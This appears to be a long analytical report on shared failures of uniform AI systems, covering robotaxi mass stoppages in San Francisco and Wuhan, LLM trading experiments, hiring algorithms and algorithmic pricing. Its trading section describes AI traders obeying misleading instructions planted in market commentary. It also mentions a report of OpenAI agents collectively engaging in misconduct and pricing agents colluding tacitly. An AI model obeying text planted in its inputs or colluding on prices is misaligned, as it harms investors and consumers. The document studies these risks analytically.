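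Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, including one of 53 minutes spent mostly on hold. According to the SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the hotline. The usual way to get a stalled car moved therefore became slow when the city most needed it. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive directly. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* counts five texts in three hours, with the locations of cars blocking traffic.

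SFMTA cautions that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The mayor's messages and the three fire department cases are stronger evidence of harm than the general gridlock, which would have occurred even without Waymo.

### Why the cars stayed on the road

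Waymo decided to suspend service almost an hour after the surge in requests. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the hearing that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic.

Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who had questioned Waymo's crash statistics, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two are hard to separate completely because the software produced the requests and the operator had too few people to answer them. Either fewer requests or more staff would have shortened the queue.

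Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" for its fleet. Missy Cummings, the robotics professor who wanted companies to disclose more about remote assistance, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. There had been a smaller warning on June 8, 2025. During another city emergency, dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

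Waymo has since made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out. Product manager Chinmay Jain said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

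This should shorten the queue, but it replaces hundreds of separate questions with one decision for the whole fleet. If staff mark the wrong area, or if the cars proceed too readily through dark junctions, many cars could make the same mistake. A partial blackout may be especially difficult, because one street can have working signals while the next has none. Waymo has not published a test of the new system in a large blackout, so its effect is uncertain.

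### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Wuhan, in central China, was one of the main cities for Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis. Police there began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31 that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police and Apollo Go staff went to the cars. The police later said that nobody was injured and that they suspected a system failure.

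In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer says at least 100 cars stopped. According to a summary on Caixin Global's page, Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan by late 2024. If only about 100 stopped, the fault missed most of the fleet and perhaps affected one area or group of cars. But the officer's figure is a minimum, and Baidu has not given its own.

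Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the city's ring road. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours, and customer service didn't answer repeated calls. Videos online showed other cars hitting stopped robotaxis from behind. The videos don't contradict the police statement that nobody was hurt, but they suggest that this was partly luck.

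Other passengers had similar trouble getting help. One told reporters that the system had disconnected several emergency calls from the car and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The overloaded hotline in San Francisco had mainly affected emergency workers, while in Wuhan passengers couldn't get through.

### What caused the Wuhan stoppage?

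Reports differ on the cause. One passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, but a customer service employee then blamed the network, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). An automated message in the car on the ring road also cited a "network issue". Both explanations could be true, since a car that loses its connection might show its driving system as unavailable. A faulty update or a wrong message from a server could also stop many cars at once.

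Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports a similar suggestion from analysts, who also considered a weakness in the system's algorithms. In either case, a safety mechanism would have stopped the cars. These are informed guesses, without supporting records from the cars or servers.

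On April 2, Wuhan's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), published in late November, gives no official cause either. The police's phrase "system failure" could describe almost any of the possible causes.

Recovery took much longer than in San Francisco. Baidu suspended its commercial service across Wuhan on April 1, and users could book cars again in three districts in early August. In one of them, Caidian, FintecDaily found that users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local authorities said Apollo Go was testing on roads in the city's economic development zone before gradually returning to commercial service, which suggests that the service had not fully recovered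 after almost eight months.

One fleet's failure can also hold back competitors whose cars kept working. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* cites a Bloomberg report that China had halted new permits for the whole industry. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, reported in July that authorisations had resumed.

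Smaller disruptions had already occurred in Wuhan. FintecDaily says that several Apollo Go cars stopped and caused congestion in July 2024, and that a map fault led the company to suspend operations that August. Every car in a fleet can receive the same faulty map, even if its driving software works well.

### July 4, 2026

Large crowds leaving San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks at the same time filled the streets with traffic, and Waymo's cars were among those that got stuck. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes rows of stationary Waymos and some that had stopped in junctions full of pedestrians. Some apparently ran out of battery and blocked the road. Waymo employees and the fire department needed several hours to reach and move the cars.

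Trock drew on news reports and social media posts, and does not say how many cars stopped or ran out of power. Many of the Waymos in the videos may just have been waiting in traffic. Two others caught fire that weekend after driving over fireworks, which was separate from the battery problem. Nobody was hurt in the fires.

An electric car uses little energy while standing still. If its computers, sensors and air conditioning need 3 kilowatts, it would use 12 kilowatt-hours in four hours, or about 13% of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. A car with plenty of charge should last through a long traffic jam, so those that ran out were probably already low after a busy evening. If so, the shared weakness was probably in how the operator planned charging and sent cars to the event. Waymo could avoid this by keeping more charge in reserve on holidays, without changing how the cars drive.

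### Different causes behind similar scenes

In all three events, robotaxis stood in the road with nobody at the wheel. The table compares what lay behind them.

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dark traffic signals | Unknown "system failure" | Traffic jam after fireworks |
| Shared weakness | Cautious policy and limited remote staff | Unknown, possibly network, servers or software | Probably charging and dispatch plans |
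| Same trigger for human drivers? | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Would another company's cars have kept going? | Perhaps, with a different policy or enough staff | Probably, unless they shared the faulty part | Probably not, but they might have had more charge |

The stoppages during the December blackout depended on both a shared policy and shared staff. If two companies had written their driving software separately but used the same support centre, their cars could still have waited in the same queue. Separate support centres would not have prevented the delays either if both fleets had asked for help at every dark signal, because both teams would have been overloaded at the same time. Like the heavy rain in the earlier example, the blackout made each car more likely to stop but didn't stop them all. Most stoppages were temporary, and many cars kept crossing dark signals.

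A lost network connection could stop cars even if they had entirely different driving policies. If two companies used the same mobile network, an outage would disconnect both fleets, but one company might have designed its cars to continue to a safe place and the other to stop where they were. If the Wuhan stoppage did begin with the network, the rule for what a car does after losing its connection mattered as much as the lost connection. Without the investigators' findings, nobody can say whether a second network, a different rule or better software testing would have prevented the stoppage.

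Smith noticed in pictures of the December blackout that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have needed to move particular cars first. If the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case, the car at the front of the jam may wait behind dozens of less urgent requests. An operator that can see the whole fleet could answer that car first and free several at once.

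### What human drivers did

Human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals in December. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that the streets "just kind of went into gridlock". Police had to direct traffic at junctions. In its filing, Waymo attributes some of its stoppages to congestion and "erratic behavior by other drivers", but doesn't say how many.

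Nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers blocked junctions, crashed at dark signals or delayed ambulances that evening. SFMTA's comparison of 42 incidents with six covers only driverless cars, so it can't show whether Waymos obstructed traffic more than other vehicles did. To compare Waymos with human drivers fairly, researchers would need the minutes of blocked road and the number of crashes per thousand dark signals crossed for both. Waymo has some of these figures for its own cars, and researchers might be able to estimate the figures for human drivers from traffic cameras.

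People have a clear advantage in a blackout because they can decide for themselves what to do. A driver who hesitates at a dark signal can follow the car ahead, respond to a police officer or simply go, without waiting for an answer from another state. Some will decide badly, but their delays don't all depend on the same 70 people. The driver can also move the car if a fire engine needs to pass.

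In Wuhan, human drivers seem to have had no unusual problem until robotaxis stopped in front of them, whereas on July 4 drivers of ordinary cars were stuck in the jam as well. Some got out to shout at the Waymos and found them empty. Ordinary cars can run out of fuel too, but cars with different owners are unlikely to start the evening with similarly low tanks.

### Is stopping safer than guessing?

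Waymo defends its confirmation requests by saying that a car should wait when it can't determine whether it can cross safely. Industry insiders quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan cars similarly, suggesting that a self-check had stopped them as a precaution. Stopping when unsure is a reasonable rule for a single car. If the car can't predict whether cross traffic will yield, a delay of a few minutes is better than a serious crash.

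The December evidence partly supports the rule. The city's filing describes delays and obstruction but no collisions with Waymos. However, a 40-minute delay to an ambulance can be fatal.

Stopping is more dangerous on a fast road. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but about 75 metres from 80 km/h. If that driver comes round a bend and sees a stationary robotaxi 50 metres ahead, they can stop in time at 40 km/h but not at 80 km/h. The rear-end collisions reported in Wuhan are consistent with this risk, although the videos don't establish how fast the cars were going.

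The best choice for one car also depends on how many others have stopped. Under the square rule from the thousand-car example, n stopped cars cause n² units of harm, so one more adds (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1. Suppose that crossing without confirmation has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a crash that does 100,000 units of harm, which makes the expected harm 10 units. A car that stops alone causes only 1 unit of harm, so it should wait. If five cars have already stopped, another adds 11 units, so crossing is slightly better, and if 100 have stopped, another adds 201.

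The probabilities here are invented, and the square rule exaggerates the harm once a road is fully blocked. But a rule that works well for one uncertain car can be wrong for a large fleet. A car's cameras can't show how many others are waiting across the city, so the operator has to send it that information. Waymo's new blackout alerts do roughly this, though the approach depends on the cars being able to cross dark junctions safely without help.

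Smith objects to treating a stop in a live lane as a safe fallback. Engineers use "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip, and Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard for that state. A car that keeps driving safely while it waits for help, or that waits after reaching such a state, would count as Level 4, the usual label for cars that need no human driver within a defined area. Smith argues that a car that merely pauses in traffic where a human driver wouldn't may belong in Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

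Instead of stopping in the lane or guessing, cars can often pull over, turn away from a blacked-out area or wait on a quieter street. After Waymo suspended its service in December, it told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to the depots in waves. In Wuhan, the passenger on the ring road said the car left the main carriageway after its emergency system finally responded. At least some of the cars could therefore have got out of the way much sooner.

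## Does uniformity help or harm AI agents in markets and hiring?

Uniformity among trading programs can make prices more or less accurate, depending on whether the information they share is right. If many programs correctly identify an underpriced share, they buy it together and its price soon rises to match the company's value. If they all make the same mistake, their trades push the price further from that value. Employers face a different problem, because two of them can't hire the same person. When both use the same ranking of applicants, the second to hire gets the applicant ranked second, without an independent assessment.

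In a 2023 speech, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could make investors herd because they would all be getting the same signal from one underlying model or data supplier (quoted in Ballestero et al.). Researchers have since tested this by letting language models trade.

### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's order into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between a share's true value and its price, such as buying a share worth $120 when it sells for $100. The residual is the part this gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent price trend. Residuals largely cancel out across many traders when they are independent, but not when they are correlated. This follows from the same variance formula that limits averaging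 in a large fleet of cars.

The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

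Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. Average capability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs when the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, and 47% when they used Elo. Sharing a provider made no significant difference with either measure. The residual variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were combined, so the residuals of many models cancelled out about as well as those of two independent traders would.

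These statistics probably overstate how certain the link with capability is. The 21 pairs come from seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. The ordinary regression that Ross and colleagues describe treats the pairs as independent observations. The two measures of capability are also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 nano has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score of the listed models but the third-highest Elo rating.

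The finding that the provider doesn't matter is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but they compare 21 pairs, which means that only seven models took part. Only three of those pairs come from the same company, too few to show that the provider doesn't matter. In Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison of exam answers, models from the same company did share more mistakes.

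Weaker models may also seem less alike simply because their answers are less consistent. Suppose two models have identical underlying reactions, but random noise makes up half the variance of each one's residuals. The correlation between their residuals is then 0.5. If noise makes up only a quarter of the variance, the correlation is 0.75, even though the underlying reactions are still identical. Averaging five answers reduces this noise but does not remove it.

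Two good models' residuals may also be correlated because both models interpreted the analysts' views correctly, not because they made the same mistake. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that residuals can reflect good reasoning. The risk also depends on how large the residuals are, and better models may have smaller ones. The regression tests only the correlation, so it doesn't show that the total risk grows with capability.

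### A market with one kind of AI trader

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each market, one language model controlled all the AI traders. The other participants were "noise traders", who bought and sold at random, and a market maker, who quoted prices. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the traders' average net buying. The researchers ran each setting five times.

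With all three models, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced noise traders. The table shows the results when every trader was an AI.

| Model | Shares ordered per unit of price gap | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The models that placed larger orders corrected the price faster. If every trader orders λ shares per unit of gap, and each share moves the price by δ, one round changes the gap like this:

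new gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap

With δ = 0.2 (an invented figure), a gap of 20 shrinks to 3.3 after five rounds if the traders behave like Gemini, and to 5.4 if they behave like Sonnet.

The same formula shows how agreement can be dangerous even when everyone knows the true value. Suppose trading is thin, so each order moves the price more, and δ is 1.5. Traders like Gemini would turn a gap of 20 into an overshoot of about 25, then one of 32 in the other direction, and the swings would keep growing until the traders ran out of cash or shares. With traders like Sonnet, the price would also overshoot, but by less each time. Traffic swings between two roads in a similar way when drivers all react to the same travel-time report.

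The experiment was an easy test for the AI traders because they received a noisy estimate of the share's true value, while the noise traders ignored value. A one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have beaten random trading. The markets included no such programs and no people, so the results don't show that language models would improve on the traders who already set prices in real markets.

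### The same misleading commentary for everyone

In the last experiment, every AI trader also received the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were mixed and harmless. In the other, all eight contained a claim that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure.

With the harmless comments, every AI order pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading ones, the pricing error rose with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AI, the error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Only 68% of Gemini traders' orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's went in the right direction.

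The value jumped from 100 to 120. If 120 is 25% too high, the correct figure is 96. The price was still near 100, so traders who believed the commentary sold a share they should have bought. Noise traders didn't read the commentary, and their mistakes still cancelled out.

Because the commentary told the agents how to trade, the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. Following instructions found in commentary is a weakness in a trading program, since anyone who can place text in its news feed might exploit it. But it is different from many models independently reaching the same wrong answer. The experiment also had no human traders for comparison, and people who read the same false claim in every newspaper might sell too.

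Each market used only one language model, so the results can't show whether a mixture would have coped better. The shared commentary might have misled a mixture too, but it misled some models more than others, so diversity could still have helped. Sonnet, the most capable model, did worst, but with only three models and three runs per setting, this is weak evidence that capability made things worse.

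### The quant losses of August 2007

Automated traders suffered losses together long before language models. In the week of August 6, 2007, several large hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost heavily, while the stock market as a whole moved much less. These "quant" funds bought shares their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, and many had ended up with similar portfolios.

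The finance researchers Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week from hedge-fund returns and a simulated trading strategy. They concluded that one large fund or trading desk had probably needed to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender had demanded more collateral. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that other funds also owned, and closing its bets against other shares raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against too. As the other funds lost money, they cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The strategies recovered much of the loss on August 10, which suggests that forced trading had driven prices away from what the companies were worth.

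Borrowing made this much worse. A fund that holds $8 of shares for every $1 of its own money loses 16% of that money when the shares fall by 2%. If its lenders or its own risk limits then require it to sell, other funds that own the same shares lose money too. If the funds had owned different shares, the first sale would have cost the others little.

The funds had written their software separately, so they were alike more in what they held than in their programs. This similarity was invisible in normal times because each fund's portfolio looked well balanced on its own. Ross and colleagues' simulation covers one stock and leaves out sales forced by lenders, so a real market of similar AI traders could be more fragile than the simulated one. It could also be less fragile, since other investors would have a reason to buy once prices had fallen too far.

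### What real markets show so far

Direct evidence about AI traders is scarce. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) lists warnings from several regulators that generative AI could make small investors trade alike, but notes that there is little data to test them. However, some early studies in the same overview found that AI helped small investors make better-informed trades. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) reviews the most closely related research on AI monoculture in finance, most of which is theory, proposed indices and simulations.

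Cryptocurrency trading is one exception. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails* (2026), by Cao, Wang and Yang, as field evidence that access to generative AI led to algorithmic monoculture there. The effect may be weaker for ordinary shares, because cryptocurrencies attract many small investors and have no company profits to anchor their prices.

Stock trading fell when ChatGPT was unavailable, according to research described by Singapore Management University. This suggests that many investors depend on one service, much as robotaxis depend on a support centre. The finding doesn't show that they trade in the same direction, because the researchers couldn't tell whether people used ChatGPT to make trading decisions, read company news or do something else.

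Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, examined how money moved into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets after unexpected changes in US monetary policy between 2000 and 2024. Herding by algorithmic funds increased outflows, but only when markets were already volatile. Funds that only reacted faster had no comparable effect, which supports the idea that similarity causes more trouble than speed.

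That result relies heavily on a few crises. The effect weakens when the researchers leave out 2008 and 2009, and it is statistically significant only if they define stressful periods by the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, rather than by calendar years. Funds can also sell together for reasons unrelated to software, such as withdrawals by their own investors. Most of the period studied came before large language models, so the result provides little evidence about them.

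### How a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents the best-known argument against monoculture in hiring, which holds even without a crisis or a faulty program. Its model has two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

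Suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57.1% of the time and the worst first 14.3% of the time. The shared algorithm does slightly better, at 59.8% and 12.7%. These accuracies are invented, but they follow the Mallows model, one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

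| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, each gets 1.236 on average, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own rankings.

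The firms do worse when they share the algorithm because, if it underrates the best applicant, that mistake affects both decisions. When they rank applicants separately, the second firm may notice someone the first overlooked. The best of the three applicants goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for any accuracy of the firms' own rankings, provided that two conditions hold:

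- **Preference for the first position:** When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second.
- **Preference for weaker competition:** A firm that chooses second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof shows that a harmful algorithm exists, not that harm is likely or large. In the three-applicant example, the firms lose only about 0.5%. Both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm does better by keeping its own ranking when the other uses the algorithm, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

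Later work suggests that the damage is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses how much value such markets can lose when firms act in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its model. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better with a shared ranking if they consider one another's choices. For instance, a small firm might approach the tenth person on the list instead of competing for the first.

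### Two signals or one

Ballestero and colleagues give a simpler example in which the shared information is no more accurate than the separate information. Half the applicants are highly productive and half are not. Two firms together have jobs for half the applicants, and each applicant is equally likely to prefer either firm. An AI agent at each firm scores applicants using either their CVs or their reference letters, which are equally informative. The score is 1 for a productive applicant or 0 for an unproductive one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

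If both agents read CVs, their scores for each applicant are identical. To fill their jobs, the firms must accept everyone who scores above 0.5. A productive applicant has a 69% chance of passing, so 69% of the people hired are productive.

If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, each applicant has two chances to pass. The firms can therefore raise their cut-off to about 1.05 and still fill every job. A productive applicant now has about a 48% chance of passing at each firm, but a 73% chance of getting at least one offer. An unproductive applicant's chance of getting at least one offer falls from 31% to 27%. The share of hires who are productive rises to 73%.

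With 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, the firms would hire about 364 productive people instead of 346. Each agent does better by reading what the other does not, so this is a divergence game, a type that copies of language models played worse than people did. Human recruiters are not fully independent either, but a 2026 study by Houser, Wang and Rao, cited by Ballestero and colleagues, found that language models' judgements of CVs were more alike than those of human-resources professionals.

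### Combining many opinions in one system

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture against several objections. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof, so he is partly reassessing his own earlier argument. One of the paper's main points is that a single system can combine many algorithms and give the result to every firm.

In the example with CVs and letters, one shared system could average the two scores. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.71. The firms would then hire everyone with an average above 0.5, and 76% of those hired would be productive. The shared system would do better than two separate ones because it would use both the CV and the letter for every decision, instead of only one of them.

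Hedden and Raghavan found the same ranking in their simulations. They gave 1,000 applicants true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each algorithm measured those values with noise of standard deviation 0.5. A system that averaged all the algorithms hired the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did noticeably worse. This held whether the firms hired in turn or all at once.

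Collecting the opinions is difficult in practice. One employer may use a personality test and another may look at applicants' social media, and a central supplier might find it too expensive to do both. To include hiring managers' judgement, the supplier would have to ask all of them about every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of automation. Hedden and Raghavan accept that combining everything may not be feasible. They expect competition to help, because a firm can find and hire good people whom the shared system has missed.

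The argument also assumes that the separate algorithms make independent errors, which favours variety. Algorithms that learn from similar data make overlapping errors, so real employers would gain less from using different ones than the increase from 69% to 73%. Averaging the algorithms in a combined system would also help less for the same reason. A combined system would also make every employer depend on one supplier, so all of them would be affected if it went down or somebody found a way to manipulate it.

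Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of experimentation perhaps the strongest objection. Suppose a shared system gives a new kind of applicant a low score after a few bad hires. If every firm follows that score, nobody hires such people again or finds out that the early cases were unlucky. To study this, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people who each chose between two options with unknown success rates and always took the one that had done better so far. The group was more likely to end up wrong about which option was better when everyone shared records than when separate groups kept their own.

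Hiring limits this problem, because firms can't all hire the same top candidate and must try people further down the list. When Hedden and Raghavan added this constraint, separate systems still did better than an ordinary shared one. A combined system that pooled everyone's initial information made better hires than either. A shared system can also keep learning by experimenting, as large online platforms do when they sometimes show results that they rate lower.

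### Does a shared algorithm shut people out?

Critics of monoculture also worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it scores poorly could be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this confuses rejections with unemployment. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and the employers fill them all, ten people will be left without a job, however many algorithms the employers use. Someone the first employer turns down can still be the best remaining choice for the next.

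Separate algorithms can also leave out someone they all rate highly. If each of the 90 employers has a different favourite, a person who comes second on every list gets no job. With three applicants, two jobs and random rankings, each applicant gets no job a third of the time, whether the employers share one ranking or use two separate ones.

The argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. A shared algorithm can exclude more people when there isn't a fixed number of separate places to fill, as when a lender approves everyone above a certain score or one actor could win every film prize. Hedden and Raghavan think lenders roughly resemble employers, though, because they have a limited amount of money to lend. They also admit that employers who all pursue the same few applicants may fail to fill some jobs.

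Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the number of algorithms can also affect who is left out. If all employers share one algorithm that is extremely biased against a group, nobody in that group gets a job. With many algorithms biased against different groups, some members of each would probably find work. On the other hand, one algorithm is easier to inspect and correct than 90. Which system is fairer therefore depends on how biased the algorithms are and whether anyone checks them.

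### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study of the question. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each type of job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers would probably reject those without human review.

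Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these shares would have been about 3% and less than 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, which allowed for each position's own rejection rate, and also found that more people were rejected for every position than chance would produce.

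Some of this excess would occur without any shared algorithm, because applicants differ in productivity. In the example with CVs and letters, the two firms' noise is independent, yet 50% of applicants get no offer, compared with 47% if the firms' decisions were unrelated. Unproductive applicants tend to do badly with both firms.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by reanalysing an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections across those companies closely matched the independent baseline. But the experiment used applications designed to be equally attractive, so separate employers had little reason to agree about who was worse. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from its algorithms and how much from differences between applicants.

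The way the system worked is better evidence of a shared cause. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad performance counted in every application made during that time. At least 42 models also served more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would also be rejected at any other company that used it.

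Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that a central scoring system would stop people from learning from a rejection and doing better next time. They reply that this objection targets a caricature, because a sensible algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as their education. But a system that stored game results for 330 days was closer to the caricature than to a sensible algorithm.

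Applying more widely usually helped. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In simulations where people applied only to plausible positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

The records also show how averages can hide discrimination. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But when the researchers examined positions separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of them. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The researchers could find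 this pattern because a single supplier held the records, which supports Hedden and Raghavan's point about inspection, but they could do so only because pymetrics gave outsiders access.

These findings are consistent with the argument about a fixed number of jobs, because Bommasani and colleagues measured recommendations, not who eventually found work. A person whom pymetrics rejected everywhere may have found a job with an employer that didn't use it. But their evidence shows that a shared supplier can make the job search much longer for some people, even if the number of people without jobs stays the same.

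### When likeness helps sellers against buyers

Agents that coordinate well can also do so in ways that harm other people. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had collectively engaged in misconduct. In markets, the main concern is that pricing programs could keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.

Suppose two petrol stations share a market of 10,000 litres a day, and each can charge any margin up to 10 cents a litre. If both charge 10 cents, they make €500 each. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents, it takes all the customers and makes €900. Its rival then has to respond, and competition may drive both down to 4 cents and €200 each. Now suppose both stations run the same program on the same information, and the program accounts for the fact that they will always set the same margin. A cut to 9 cents would happen at both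 stations at once and reduce each one's profit to €450. The program therefore keeps the margin at 10 cents, and drivers pay more than they would if the stations competed.

Programs can arrive at high prices without such reasoning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a rival's price cut with a period of low prices before gradually raising them again. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices quickly, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

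The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared stations' profit margins before and after they appeared to adopt it. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, so the software wasn't simply better at setting prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, which makes the size of the effect less certain.

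These studies show that automated sellers can weaken competition, but they don't isolate the effect of uniformity. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, prices also stayed high when the sellers had different costs. Two stations in Germany could have used software from different suppliers. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare markets where sellers run the same program with markets where they run different but equally good ones.

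Trading algorithms may coordinate in similar ways. According to Toledo and colleagues, Dou and colleagues (2025) showed that these algorithms can learn to collude without explicit communication. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, modelled a speculative attack, in which traders profit from betting against a currency or another asset only if enough of them do it at once. Learning algorithms could coordinate on the attack more effectively than human traders, particularly when the asset's underlying value was very uncertain. Such coordination benefits the traders but creates a crisis for everyone who depends on the asset.

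## Which designs and rules keep the benefits of uniformity and limit shared failures?

Companies can make their agents predictable by agreeing on how the agents must behave towards one another, while still using separate software, networks and staff. Separately built fleets can still stop together in a blackout, so operators also need to release updates gradually, get cars out of traffic when help doesn't come, and prepare for many requests at once. The main rules for driverless cars mostly require checks of single cars and companies' written plans, not of how a whole fleet copes with a failure.

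### Common behaviour, separate systems

A standard of this kind would cover only what agents need to know about each other. For cars, it might look like this:

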